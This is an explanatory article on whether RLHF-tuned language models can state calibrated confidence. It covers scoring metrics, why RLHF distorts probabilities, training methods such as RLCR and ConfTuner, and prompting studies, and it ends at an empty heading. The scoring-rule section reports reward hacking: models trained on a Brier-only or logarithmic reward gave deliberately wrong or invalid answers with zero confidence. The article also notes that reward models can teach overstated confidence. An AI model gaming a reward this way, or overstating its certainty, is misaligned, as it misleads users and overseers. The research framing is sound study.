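# Can RLHF-tuned language models state calibrated confidence in words?

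## What calibration is, and why RLHF disturbs a model's probabilities

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a forecaster is and how often the forecaster is right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she gives. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence p, a fraction p are right. Users need calibrated confidence to judge which answers to trust, because a model's wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones.

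Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Most then train it on sample instructions with good replies, a form of supervised fine-tuning called instruction tuning. Many go on to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare replies, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards replies that the reward model scores highly. The tuned model is far easier to use than the base model but tends to be worse calibrated.

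As a remedy, several research groups have proposed asking the model how sure it is. This idea raises four questions that people often treat as one. Can developers train a model to state calibrated confidence? Does an ordinary tuned model do so when simply asked? Is the stated confidence better calibrated than the model's internal probabilities? And is the stated confidence higher for right answers than for wrong ones?

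### Four signals of confidence

Researchers have to choose how to measure a language model's confidence, because no single number inside the model represents it. The most direct measure is token probability. At each step the model's output layer assigns a probability to every possible next token, so after a multiple-choice question a researcher can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large base models were well calibrated on this kind of question, as long as the prompt listed the options with letters. Token probabilities are harder to interpret for open questions. A model asked for the capital of France may split its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", and then the probability of any one wording understates its confidence in the answer.

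Kadavath and colleagues dealt with this by asking the model a second question. After the model proposes an answer, the researchers show it the original question and its answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and record the probability of "True", which they call P(True). P(True) was reasonably well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples. Without them, it was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%.

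Sampling agreement takes more computing but needs no access to the output layer. Researchers ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and count how often the replies agree. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, draw 50 replies to each question, group those with the same meaning, and use the largest group's share as the model's confidence.

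Stated confidence, which most papers call verbalized confidence, is whatever the model writes about its own certainty. It can be a number such as "80%" or a phrase such as "very likely". Confidence "in words" covers both, though a researcher has to give the phrase a numerical value before scoring it. Unlike the other signals, stated confidence is part of the reply, and a model can write "80%" beside an answer to which its output layer assigned a probability of 99%.

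### Scoring ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. There are three common ways to score the confidence that goes with those answers.

For expected calibration error, or ECE, one sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence (ten groups is usual), finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

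ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in group − average confidence in group|

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better for both ECE and Brier. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A higher AUROC is better, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

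| Confidence on the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 60% every time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 90% on the six right, 10% on the four wrong | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.0 |

Saying 90% every time overshoots the true rate of 60% by thirty points, so the ECE is 0.30. Saying 60% every time brings the ECE to zero, but it doesn't help the user find the four bad answers, because it only restates the model's overall score. The Brier score of 0.24 reflects this, since it is barely better than the 0.25 that a constant 50% would get on any set of questions. The confidences that separate right from wrong perfectly have a worse ECE than the constant 60%, because the 90% should have been 100% and the 10% should have been zero.

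A low ECE does not show that a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. When Kadavath and colleagues added worked examples to the P(True) prompt, calibration improved but AUROC mostly did not. *CALIBER* (2026), which compares several ways of training models to give confidence, warns that a method that improves only one of ECE and AUROC can make the other worse.

### What tuning did to the probabilities

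The best-known evidence that tuning harms calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The plots compare the probability the model gave to an option with how often that option was correct, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large test of academic and professional knowledge. The ECE rose about tenfold, from 0.007 before post-training (the stages after pretraining) to 0.074 afterwards.

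An average gap of seven points is modest, and the plots cover one model on one kind of question. They also compare only the start and end of the process, so they don't show which stage caused the miscalibration. Nakkiran and colleagues examined the stages separately by measuring sampling agreement in three versions of the open model Mistral-7B. The base version and a version with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than a third, which had also gone through direct preference optimization (DPO) and was significantly miscalibrated. DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same pattern in a small Qwen model, where supervised fine-tuning gave calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning degraded it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) finds that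 newer tuned open models are still worse calibrated than their base versions.

In what they describe as a quick experiment, Kadavath and colleagues found that a model Anthropic had tuned with RLHF to be helpful and harmless looked very poorly calibrated, but that adjusting its temperature largely fixed this. Temperature is a number T that divides the output layer's raw scores before the model turns them into probabilities, and a value above 1 flattens the distribution. They used the same value, T = 2.5, for three different evaluations. At that temperature, a model that had put 97% on one of two options puts 80% on it, while an even split stays even.

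This result is encouraging. Dividing every score by the same number adds no knowledge, so the information about which answers were doubtful must have survived RLHF in a compressed form. But Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways no temperature could fix, and temperature scaling helped less in a later test. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) fitted one temperature on general instruction data and applied it to Meta's tuned model Llama-2-7b-Chat. ECE on MMLU fell only from 0.298 to 0.270. A method that predicts a separate temperature for every token reduced it to 0.125.

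Part of the failure may come from how the temperature was fitted. Xie and colleagues point out that the tokens carrying an actual answer are a small share of ordinary text, so a temperature that suits the text as a whole can leave the answers overconfident. A single temperature worked much better for the larger Llama-2-13b-Chat on trivia questions, cutting its ECE from 0.150 to 0.065. Temperature scaling can therefore improve calibration, but the improvement depends on the model and the task, and the method requires access to the model's scores.

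### Matching a distribution and making the best guess

*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) uses a biased coin to explain why RLHF disturbs a model's probabilities. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a model gives the word "heads" probability q.

Pretraining scores the model by cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the training text records the tosses accurately, the average loss is −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q). This is smallest at q = 0.6, where it is 0.67, compared with 0.98 at q = 0.9. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability.

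If the model now gets one point for every correct call, its average reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.2q. This rises until q = 1, so the best policy is to call heads every time. The same policy would be best for a coin that landed heads 51% or 99% of the time, so the model's probability of saying "heads" no longer indicates anything about the coin except which side is more likely.

In practice, RLHF changes the probabilities less than this, because developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. At the optimum, each answer's new probability is its old one multiplied by e^(reward ÷ β), where β is the weight of the penalty, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If β is 0.1, the coin-calling model moves from 60% heads to about 92%, and a smaller β moves it closer to 100%. When the reward favours answers that were already likely, the result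 resembles the old distribution at a lower temperature, which would explain why raising the temperature improved calibration so much for Kadavath and colleagues.

The coin example shows what cross-entropy favours in the ideal case, but it doesn't explain why real models would end up calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a miscalibrated model still has room to lower its loss. If a base model is 70% confident on certain questions but right on only 60% of them, it could lower its loss by giving its top answer to those questions somewhat less probability. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. Their argument assumes that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn, which is a fairly weak assumption and fits the data. Across more than 650 experiments, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, nearly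 all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including the small ones. Many tuned models were not, and they were usually overconfident.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) finds that overconfidence also grows under reinforcement learning without human raters, when models are rewarded for correct answers to checkable problems. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary benchmarks also encourage overconfidence, because most give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a guess is always worth making. Nakkiran and colleagues found that even base models, which have had no reward training, became miscalibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering, though they were underconfident rather than overconfident.

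### The case for reporting the probability

Wagner and Abend conclude from the coin example that researchers who complain that a tuned model's token probabilities are overconfident have made "a category error". They argue that the model's task is to produce the best answer, and that the probability with which it produces that answer is not supposed to equal the chance that the answer is right. Suppose one model replies with a date of birth and another replies with the same date plus a remark that it is not sure. If the goal is accuracy, both should produce that date every time, and the difference in confidence appears only in the remark.

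They do not trust a base model's probabilities as a guide to the world either, because people write about the world selectively. For example, writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow, and language models are biased towards describing bananas as green. They recommend having the model state the probability in its output, as a figure or in a phrase like "likely a but possibly b". Someone who thinks a coin favours heads by 60 to 40 has to answer "heads" to be as accurate as possible when calling the toss. If asked for the chance of heads instead, they can be both accurate and candid by answering "60%".

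The criticism of token probabilities goes a little too far. Base models are calibrated on exam-style questions, and the temperature repair shows that a tuned model's probabilities can still hold usable information about correctness. The argument for stated confidence is better, but it assumes that training doesn't distort what the model states. RLHF rewards or discourages the tokens in "60%" along with the rest of the reply. If the reward model gives higher scores to replies that sound confident, then "95%" earns more than "60%" and the model learns to write "95%". *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found a bias of this kind.

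Wagner and Abend concede that current models often report probabilities badly, but they blame the models' knowledge or reasoning and hold that the objective is sound. But a reward that favours assurance is a flaw in the objective, and even a model with excellent information would learn to overstate its confidence. Reporting the true probability is the best policy only if training scores the reported number against the outcome, which standard RLHF does not do. The Brier score is one suitable measure. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, a report of s has an expected score of 0.6(1 − s)² + 0.4s², which is lowest, and therefore best, at s = 0.6.

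## Training a model to state its confidence: Lin, Hilton and Evans, and later methods

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) gave what they believed was the first demonstration that a language model can learn to state calibrated confidence in its own answers. They fine-tuned the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. It was a base model, so the experiment can't show whether such training repairs the damage that RLHF does to calibration.

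### Training GPT-3 on its own accuracy

Lin and colleagues chose arithmetic because GPT-3's abilities there differ so much from people's that it could not become calibrated by imitating how confident people sound. Their test suite, CalibratedMath, has 21 tasks, including addition, rounding and finding remainders. Most tasks have subtasks that vary the number of digits and the number format.

Nobody can observe the true chance that GPT-3 will get a particular arithmetic question right, so Lin, Hilton and Evans used its estimated accuracy on each type of question instead. They collected GPT-3's answers to 100 examples of each type and labelled all 100 with the estimate for that type. If GPT-3 got 44% of a certain kind of subtraction right, they labelled every example of that kind "44%", whether the answer was right or wrong. The full set had about 10,000 examples, but they stopped training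 after about 2,700, when the error stopped falling. They held GPT-3's answers fixed throughout, so only the stated confidence could change.

These labels are crude. Lin and colleagues point out that "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low-confidence label because GPT-3 fails at most two-digit multiplications. A model trained on such labels learns which types of question it tends to get wrong, but it can't learn directly from them to spot a mistake, since right and wrong answers to the same type of question have the same label.

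The training questions all involved addition or subtraction. One test set had questions with many right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208", and the other had multiplication and division questions. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training questions and 65% on the many-answer questions, so a model that had only learned to state low confidence would do badly on the many-answer set. The table gives Brier scores multiplied by 100 (lower is better).

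| Source of confidence | Many right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, as a number | 22.0 | 15.5 |
| Token probability | 37.4 | 10.4 |
| P(True), after fine-tuning | 33.7 | 11.7 |
| The same guess every time | 34.1 | 15.3 |

Stated confidence was much better calibrated than token probability or P(True) on questions with many correct answers, although it was still too low. Token probability is at a disadvantage on these questions because the model may split its probability among dozens of correct answers. P(True) doesn't have this problem but did almost as badly, which Lin and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

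On multiplication and division, stated confidence did worse than token probability and no better than a constant guess. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 19.0 points, the worst of the four, compared with 9.4 for token probability. The many-answer result also depended on the training questions. When the researchers trained on multiplication and division instead, stated confidence scored 36.3 on the many-answer set, barely better than token probability. The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to state its confidence and apply some of that skill to new questions, but weak evidence that the stated figure is better than the token probability.

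In another version, GPT-3 chose one of five labels, which the researchers converted to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better as labels than "lowest", "low", "medium", "high" and "highest". So the model seems to have learned what each label stood for from its training examples, with little help from the words' ordinary meanings.

### Did GPT-3 already have the information?

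Lin and colleagues argue that GPT-3 had learned to express uncertainty it already had. Their best evidence is how few examples it needed. With 50 randomly chosen examples in the prompt, and no change to the model's weights, calibration came close to the fine-tuned level. Fifty examples cover only a small part of the range of question types, so it's hard to see how GPT-3 could have worked out from them alone which questions it would get wrong. (The test was slightly generous, since it averaged the model's five likeliest confidence figures and did not take the one it would have written.)

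The researchers checked whether GPT-3 had merely picked up simple signs of difficulty. They fitted a statistical model to the same training labels, using only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. It scored 29.7 on the many-answer questions and 17.7 on multiplication and division, where lower is better. The paper compares these scores with 29.0 and 12.7 for stated confidence, which differ from its main results but match its appendix's figures for the five-label version. The numerical version, at 22.0 and 15.5, also beats the statistical model on both sets. This rules out the explanation that GPT-3 relied only on these simple signs, though it could still have been using subtler ones.

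Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, fitted linear probes to models that had no special training in stating confidence. A linear probe makes a prediction from a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. In the base model Qwen2.5-7B, one probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with how often the model would answer a question correctly. A second probe predicted the confidence the model would state. The cosine similarity between the two sets of weights was below 0.04 at every layer (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

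This supports half of Lin and colleagues' argument. An untrained model contains information about its likely errors but appears not to use it when writing a number, so training has to connect the information to the number. The lack of alignment is less striking than it sounds, because almost any two unrelated directions are close to perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. The two probes also used activations from different prompts.

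Miao and Ungar found firmer evidence that the second signal matters by intervening on it. They computed the average difference between a model's activations when it stated high confidence and when it stated low confidence, then added or subtracted this difference while the model was rating itself. On mathematics problems, shifting the activations in one direction raised Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence from 45% to 86%, and shifting them in the other lowered it to 18%. Differences computed from base models also shifted the confidence of their tuned versions, so at least part of this mechanism survives tuning. When Miao and Ungar used the accuracy signal to decide how much to adjust the stated confidence, calibration improved four- to sevenfold.

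### Rewarding the right number

Lin and colleagues considered their method less principled than reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule, which they left to others. A scoring rule is attractive because nobody has to estimate the right confidence in advance. Training requires only a label for whether each answer was correct.

The Brier score works here as it did for the coin. If an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right and the model states a confidence of s, the expected loss is

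0.7(1 − s)² + 0.3s² = 0.21 + (s − 0.7)²

The 0.21 is unavoidable, because nobody can know whether this answer will be right. The second term is the penalty for stating the wrong figure. Stating 70% gives an average loss of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for 100% and 0.25 for 50%. Over many such answers, training pushes the model towards 70%, even though no example was labelled 70%.

Used alone, this loss has a loophole. A model can give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state 0% confidence, and lose nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, saw this happen: when they trained a model's whole reply on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration became perfect. Their own method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), adds a point for a correct answer:

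reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − Brier loss

If a model's answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². That is 0.49 when p is 70%, 0.16 when p is 40%, and 0 when the model deliberately gives a wrong answer. The model maximizes its expected reward by giving its most probable answer and stating the true chance that it is right.

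Some proper scoring rules can still reward a model for answering wrongly on purpose. If s is the stated confidence, the logarithmic score imposes a penalty of −ln s for a right answer and −ln(1 − s) for a wrong one, so the penalty has no upper limit. With one point added for correctness, an answer with an honest 60% confidence scores about −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores 0. Damani and colleagues tested this on a guessing game in which the model predicted the next draw from five options. Under the logarithmic score, it almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, whereas under the Brier score it kept guessing and was right 34% of the time. On ordinary questions, the logarithmic score didn't lead to this behavior, but the model was slightly less accurate and less well calibrated than under the Brier score.

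### Results on familiar and new tasks

Under RLCR, a model reasons about the question, answers, writes an analysis of what might be wrong, and then states a confidence between 0 and 1. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 examples from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked information it needed. For comparison, they trained another copy with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers. The two models had similar accuracy, at 62% and 63%, but the ECE was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 without it. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only to 0.34, so most of the gain came from the reward.

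Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, use the logarithmic score but avoid the loophole in another way. The model answers first, and training then holds that answer fixed and changes only how the model chooses a confidence from 0 to 10, so it gains nothing by answering wrongly on purpose. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a tuned model, on TriviaQA, and its accuracy stayed at 63%.

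In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a model to state its confidence without reinforcement learning. They take the probability that the model gives to each confidence figure from 0 to 100, calculate the Brier loss for each figure, and average the losses, weighted by those probabilities. Ordinary fine-tuning can then reduce this average directly. They prove that the average is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the figure closest to its true chance of being right. Training on 2,000 questions took four minutes on four graphics processors.

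The table gives results before and after training. The new-task results are averages over six datasets for Damani and colleagues, two for Bani-Harouni and colleagues, and four for Li and colleagues. Since the datasets differ, the rows don't show which method is best.

| Study and starting model | ECE, training task | ECE, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.53 → 0.03 | 0.40 → 0.21 | 0.54 → 0.68 |
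| Damani and colleagues: OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, tuned | 0.79 → 0.09 | 0.48 → 0.20 | 0.56 → 0.65 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, tuned | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.37 → 0.20 | 0.53 → 0.65 |
| Li and colleagues: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, tuned | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.57 → 0.66 |

Three of the four rows start from tuned models, so unlike the GPT-3 experiment, they can help show whether further training repairs calibration after tuning. Tuned models can clearly learn to state calibrated confidence. The skill carries over only partly to new tasks, where the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy is still 13 to 21 points. An AUROC of about 0.66 means that, given one right and one wrong answer, the model assigns higher confidence to the wrong one about a third of the time.

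The averages also hide some failures. After Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a model on trivia, its ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11 on medical exam questions but barely changed on common-sense questions, from 0.28 to 0.29, though AUROC did rise there. Li and colleagues reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on HotpotQA only from 0.63 to 0.42.

The confidence that later models are trained to state compares better with token probability than GPT-3's did. On TriviaQA, Bani-Harouni and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.86 for stated confidence, against 0.78 for the probability of the answer's tokens and 0.82 for sampling agreement. Damani and colleagues report more mixed results. On HotpotQA, the ordinarily trained model's token probabilities were far worse calibrated than RLCR's stated confidence, but they separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better (0.72 against 0.69). On new tasks,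 stated confidence separated them better (0.68 against 0.60).

The training can also carry over from numbers to words. Li and colleagues trained Llama only on percentages, then asked it for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence. Its average AUROC was 0.65, up from 0.57 before training. When they simply asked it to express its uncertainty, it wrote remarks such as "I'm fairly certain, but there's a chance I could be mistaken". GPT-4o converted these remarks to percentages, and the ECE was 0.15, down from 0.19 before training. Unlike the version of GPT-3 that learned to say "john" and "sam", this model connected its training to the ordinary meaning of the words.

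### What the training changes

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a reward algebraically the same as RLCR's and compared the model before and after training. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 with little change in accuracy. The share of the model's errors stated with more than 70% confidence fell from 89% to 4%. Before training, the model's last layers favoured high confidence figures for both right and wrong answers. After training, they shifted many of the wrong answers towards low figures, while the model's internal representations stayed largely the same. Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpened a signal the model already had, which fits Miao and Ungar's finding of a disconnected accuracy signal.

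A model trained to state its confidence may be drawing on more than its own internal state. Li and colleagues trained Llama to rate GPT-4o's answers, and its ratings were better calibrated than GPT-4o's own, with an average ECE of 0.10 against 0.16. Llama had no access to GPT-4o's internal state, so it must have relied on the question and the answer. A model rating its own answers can use the same evidence, so good calibration alone doesn't show how much its ratings depend on its internal state.

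### Confidence stuck at the top of the scale

A scoring rule determines which confidence figure is best, but reinforcement learning can reward a figure only if the model sometimes states it. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) show why this matters for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They sampled answers to mathematics problems from three such models, including Qwen3-8B. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated confidence below 50%, and the figures clustered at a few high values even when the answers were wrong.

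The training signal for each confidence figure is provably proportional to how often the model states it. If a model states "95%" on 99 occasions out of 100, all the other figures share the remaining 1% and receive very little training signal. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence was still concentrated on a few high values. Its accuracy was 39 points lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 10 points lower.

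Wang and colleagues say that AUROC did not rise during this training, but in their own test results its average on mathematics rose from 0.72 before RLCR to 0.82 after it. The bunching seems to limit the reward's effect without eliminating it.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning, similar to what Lin and colleagues did with GPT-3. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. If the model gets a question right 60% of the time, its right answers have a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%. This removes the main flaw in the GPT-3 labels, which were the same for right and wrong answers. They then select equal numbers of examples for each target, so that the model is trained on the whole scale.

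Starting RLCR from this point reduced ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other questions. AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 and from 0.69 to 0.71, respectively. CalibSFT also improved the average results of four other reinforcement learning methods. It was less reliable without reinforcement learning, since AUROC on the other questions fell from 0.66 to 0.61. *RL-ARC* (2026) instead uses both the confidence that a model states during its reasoning and the figure it gives with its answer.

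The experiments with scoring rules used small models, mostly of seven to nine billion parameters, so they don't show how well the methods work on the largest models. They also used questions whose answers a program or another model could check. Advice and open-ended writing, where developers depend most on human preferences, are harder to check this way.

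## Asking tuned models for their confidence: Tian et al. and its re-tests

Most people who use a language model can't retrain it, and with a closed model they often can't see its token probabilities, but they can still ask it how sure it is. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested how well this works without extra training on five tuned models: OpenAI's ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2, and Meta's Llama-2-70B-Chat. All five are now long out of date, but people still cite the study for the claim that a tuned model's stated confidence is better calibrated than its token probabilities.

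The test used short factual questions: 1,000 from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and all 817 from TruthfulQA, which checks whether models repeat popular misconceptions.

### One guess, several guesses or a phrase

The simplest prompt asks for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". Another asks for two or four guesses, each with a probability, and the researchers take the guess with the highest probability as the model's answer. A third asks for one guess and a phrase from a fixed list that describes how likely the guess is to be correct.

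To score the phrases, Tian and colleagues used a social media survey in which 123 people said what probability such phrases suggested to them. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) lists the survey's values, which include 95% for "almost certain", 70% for "likely" and 2% for "almost no chance". In a second version, Tian and colleagues replaced each survey value with the model's accuracy when it used that phrase.

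Tian et al. also needed the models' own probabilities for comparison, but many of the companies did not release them. They instead used agreement among ten sampled answers to each question as the baseline. The table shows the ECE of each method for ChatGPT.

| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling agreement (baseline) | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| One guess with a probability | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
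| Two guesses with probabilities | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.361 |
| Four guesses with probabilities | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Phrase, survey values | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| Phrase, fitted values | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

### Why listing alternatives helped

On TriviaQA, asking for one guess and its probability halved the expected calibration error (ECE), and asking for more guesses added little. On SciQ, asking for one guess lowered ECE only from 0.256 to 0.234, while asking for four lowered it to 0.065, so nearly nine tenths of the improvement came from the additional guesses.

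The other models showed a similar pattern. On SciQ, asking for one guess raised ECE above the baseline for both Claude models, from 0.216 to 0.265 for Claude 1 and from 0.181 to 0.204 for Claude 2. With four guesses, all five models had lower ECE than the baseline on SciQ and TruthfulQA. On TriviaQA, though, GPT-4 had lower ECE with one guess (0.024) than with four (0.041).

The timing of the request also mattered. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for one guess and then for its probability in a second message, its ECE on SciQ was 0.340, well above the baseline. "Just ask" is therefore a slightly misleading summary of the results, since some ways of asking produced worse calibration than not asking.

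Tian and colleagues asked for several guesses because psychologists had found that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. But the extra guesses may have helped mainly by lowering the confidence stated for the top guess. The researchers also tried temperature scaling on the stated confidences, fitting a single number on a fifth of the questions and testing it on the rest. This cut ChatGPT's one-guess ECE on SciQ from 0.234 to 0.084, most of the way to the four-guess result, without any new information about which answers were wrong. On TruthfulQA, scaling cut the one-guess ECE only from 0.389 to 0.256, compared with 0.203 for four guesses without scaling.

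### Phrases compared with numbers

When asked for one guess, ChatGPT was better calibrated in phrases than in numbers on all three datasets, even when the phrases were converted to probabilities using the survey's values. GPT-4 was better calibrated in phrases on SciQ and TruthfulQA but worse on TriviaQA. Numbers were better calibrated when the model listed four guesses. Tian and colleagues concluded that models can express uncertainty in numbers at least as well as in words.

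Fitting a probability to each phrase from data greatly improved calibration. ChatGPT's ECE fell from 0.166 to 0.064 on SciQ and from 0.306 to 0.125 on TruthfulQA. The researchers measured how often answers given with each phrase were correct on four fifths of the questions, then tested those values on the remaining fifth. The method therefore needs questions with known answers, and it helps only someone who has the table of fitted values. A user without it will still take "highly likely" to mean about 90%, whatever the fitted value.

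Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, fitted values to a much larger set of phrases and compared them with human ratings. For GPT-4o on SciQ, "almost certain" had a fitted value of 0.68, compared with a human rating of 0.92, and "very likely" had a value of 0.36, compared with 0.85. They conclude that language models use these phrases with different meanings than people do.

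The fitted values don't quite show that, because they describe how often GPT-4o was right when it used a phrase. A low value for "very likely" could equally mean that GPT-4o understands the phrase as people do but is overconfident. Petridis and Pelechrinis (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, found evidence for this reading. They asked 19 models to put numbers on eleven phrases, and the models largely reproduced the human pattern, except that they gave negative phrases such as "unlikely" values that were too high. Some of Duan and colleagues' values also look unreliable. The fit put "likely" at exactly zero and gave "very likely", "can" and "reasonable to assume" the same value, which suggests that GPT-4o used some of these phrases too rarely for a good estimate.

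Fitting the values assigned to confidence phrases is useful in practice. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the values people assign to GPT-4o's phrases gave an AUROC of 0.41, which is worse than chance. Duan and colleagues raised it to about 0.6 by fitting the values. Changing the values can reorder the phrases, so unlike temperature scaling, it can better separate right answers from wrong ones.

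Later studies found better results for confidence expressed in words than Tian and colleagues did. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it used words and in 80% when it used a numerical scale. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Another language model rated the hedging in each reply, and on average these ratings scored better on ECE and AUROC than either stated numbers or token probabilities.

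Part of that advantage may come from the rating model. Small models often ignored the instructions, and the rater tended to treat their malformed replies as uncertain. Many of those replies were also wrong, so the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones even though the small models hadn't expressed any doubt. Numerical confidence is also less precise than it looks. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that the three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of responses on a 0–100 scale.

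### What the 2023 comparison measured

*Just Ask for Calibration* describes its baseline as the model's conditional probability, but it estimates this roughly, from ten samples, so the confidence can only be a multiple of 10%. Tian and colleagues tried twenty samples with ChatGPT and saw no meaningful improvement, so the coarseness probably mattered little. They sampled the Claude models with the default settings, which drew each token only from the most likely tokens that together held 70% of the probability. Excluding the less likely tokens makes repeated answers agree more often than they would if sampled from the full distribution, which probably made the baseline look more overconfident than the models' actual probabilities.

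The study therefore supports a narrower claim than people usually cite it for, namely that in 2023 a carefully worded request often gave better calibrated confidence than agreement among ten samples.

Even this narrower result has not held up well with newer models. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, compared a ten-guess version of the prompt with agreement among ten samples. They tested four small open models on TriviaQA and two larger closed ones on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. Stated confidence had higher ECE and lower AUROC than sampling agreement for every model except Google's small Gemma 3. The ECE of stated confidence was 0.338 for GPT-4.1 and 0.535 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 0.220 and 0.170 for sampling agreement.

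Tian and colleagues found less improvement in ranking than in calibration. They report AUC, which is easy to confuse with AUROC. AUC here is the average accuracy over a growing share of the answers, starting with the most confident ones. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, AUC equals the model's overall accuracy, so a score of 0.87 on easy trivia may be weak evidence that the model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

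For ChatGPT with four guesses, AUC rose only from 0.869 to 0.896 on TriviaQA and from 0.752 to 0.763 on SciQ. With one guess on TriviaQA, AUC fell from 0.915 to 0.839 for Claude 1 and from 0.865 to 0.793 for Llama 2. The gain was larger on TruthfulQA, where GPT-4's AUC rose from 0.462 to 0.622. Each prompt produced its own answers, so some of these changes may reflect how many answers were right rather than how well the model ranked them.

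Tian et al. say that stated confidence is often better calibrated than the model's probabilities, "reversing some of this degradation", meaning the harm done by RLHF. They don't say that it restores the base model's calibration, and they had no base versions of the closed models to compare. They could compare base and tuned versions of Llama-2-70B, but its stated confidence gave what they call mixed results. They also point out that their questions tested only short factual recall, which leaves open how well the method works on reasoning or longer answers.

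### Where to read the token probability

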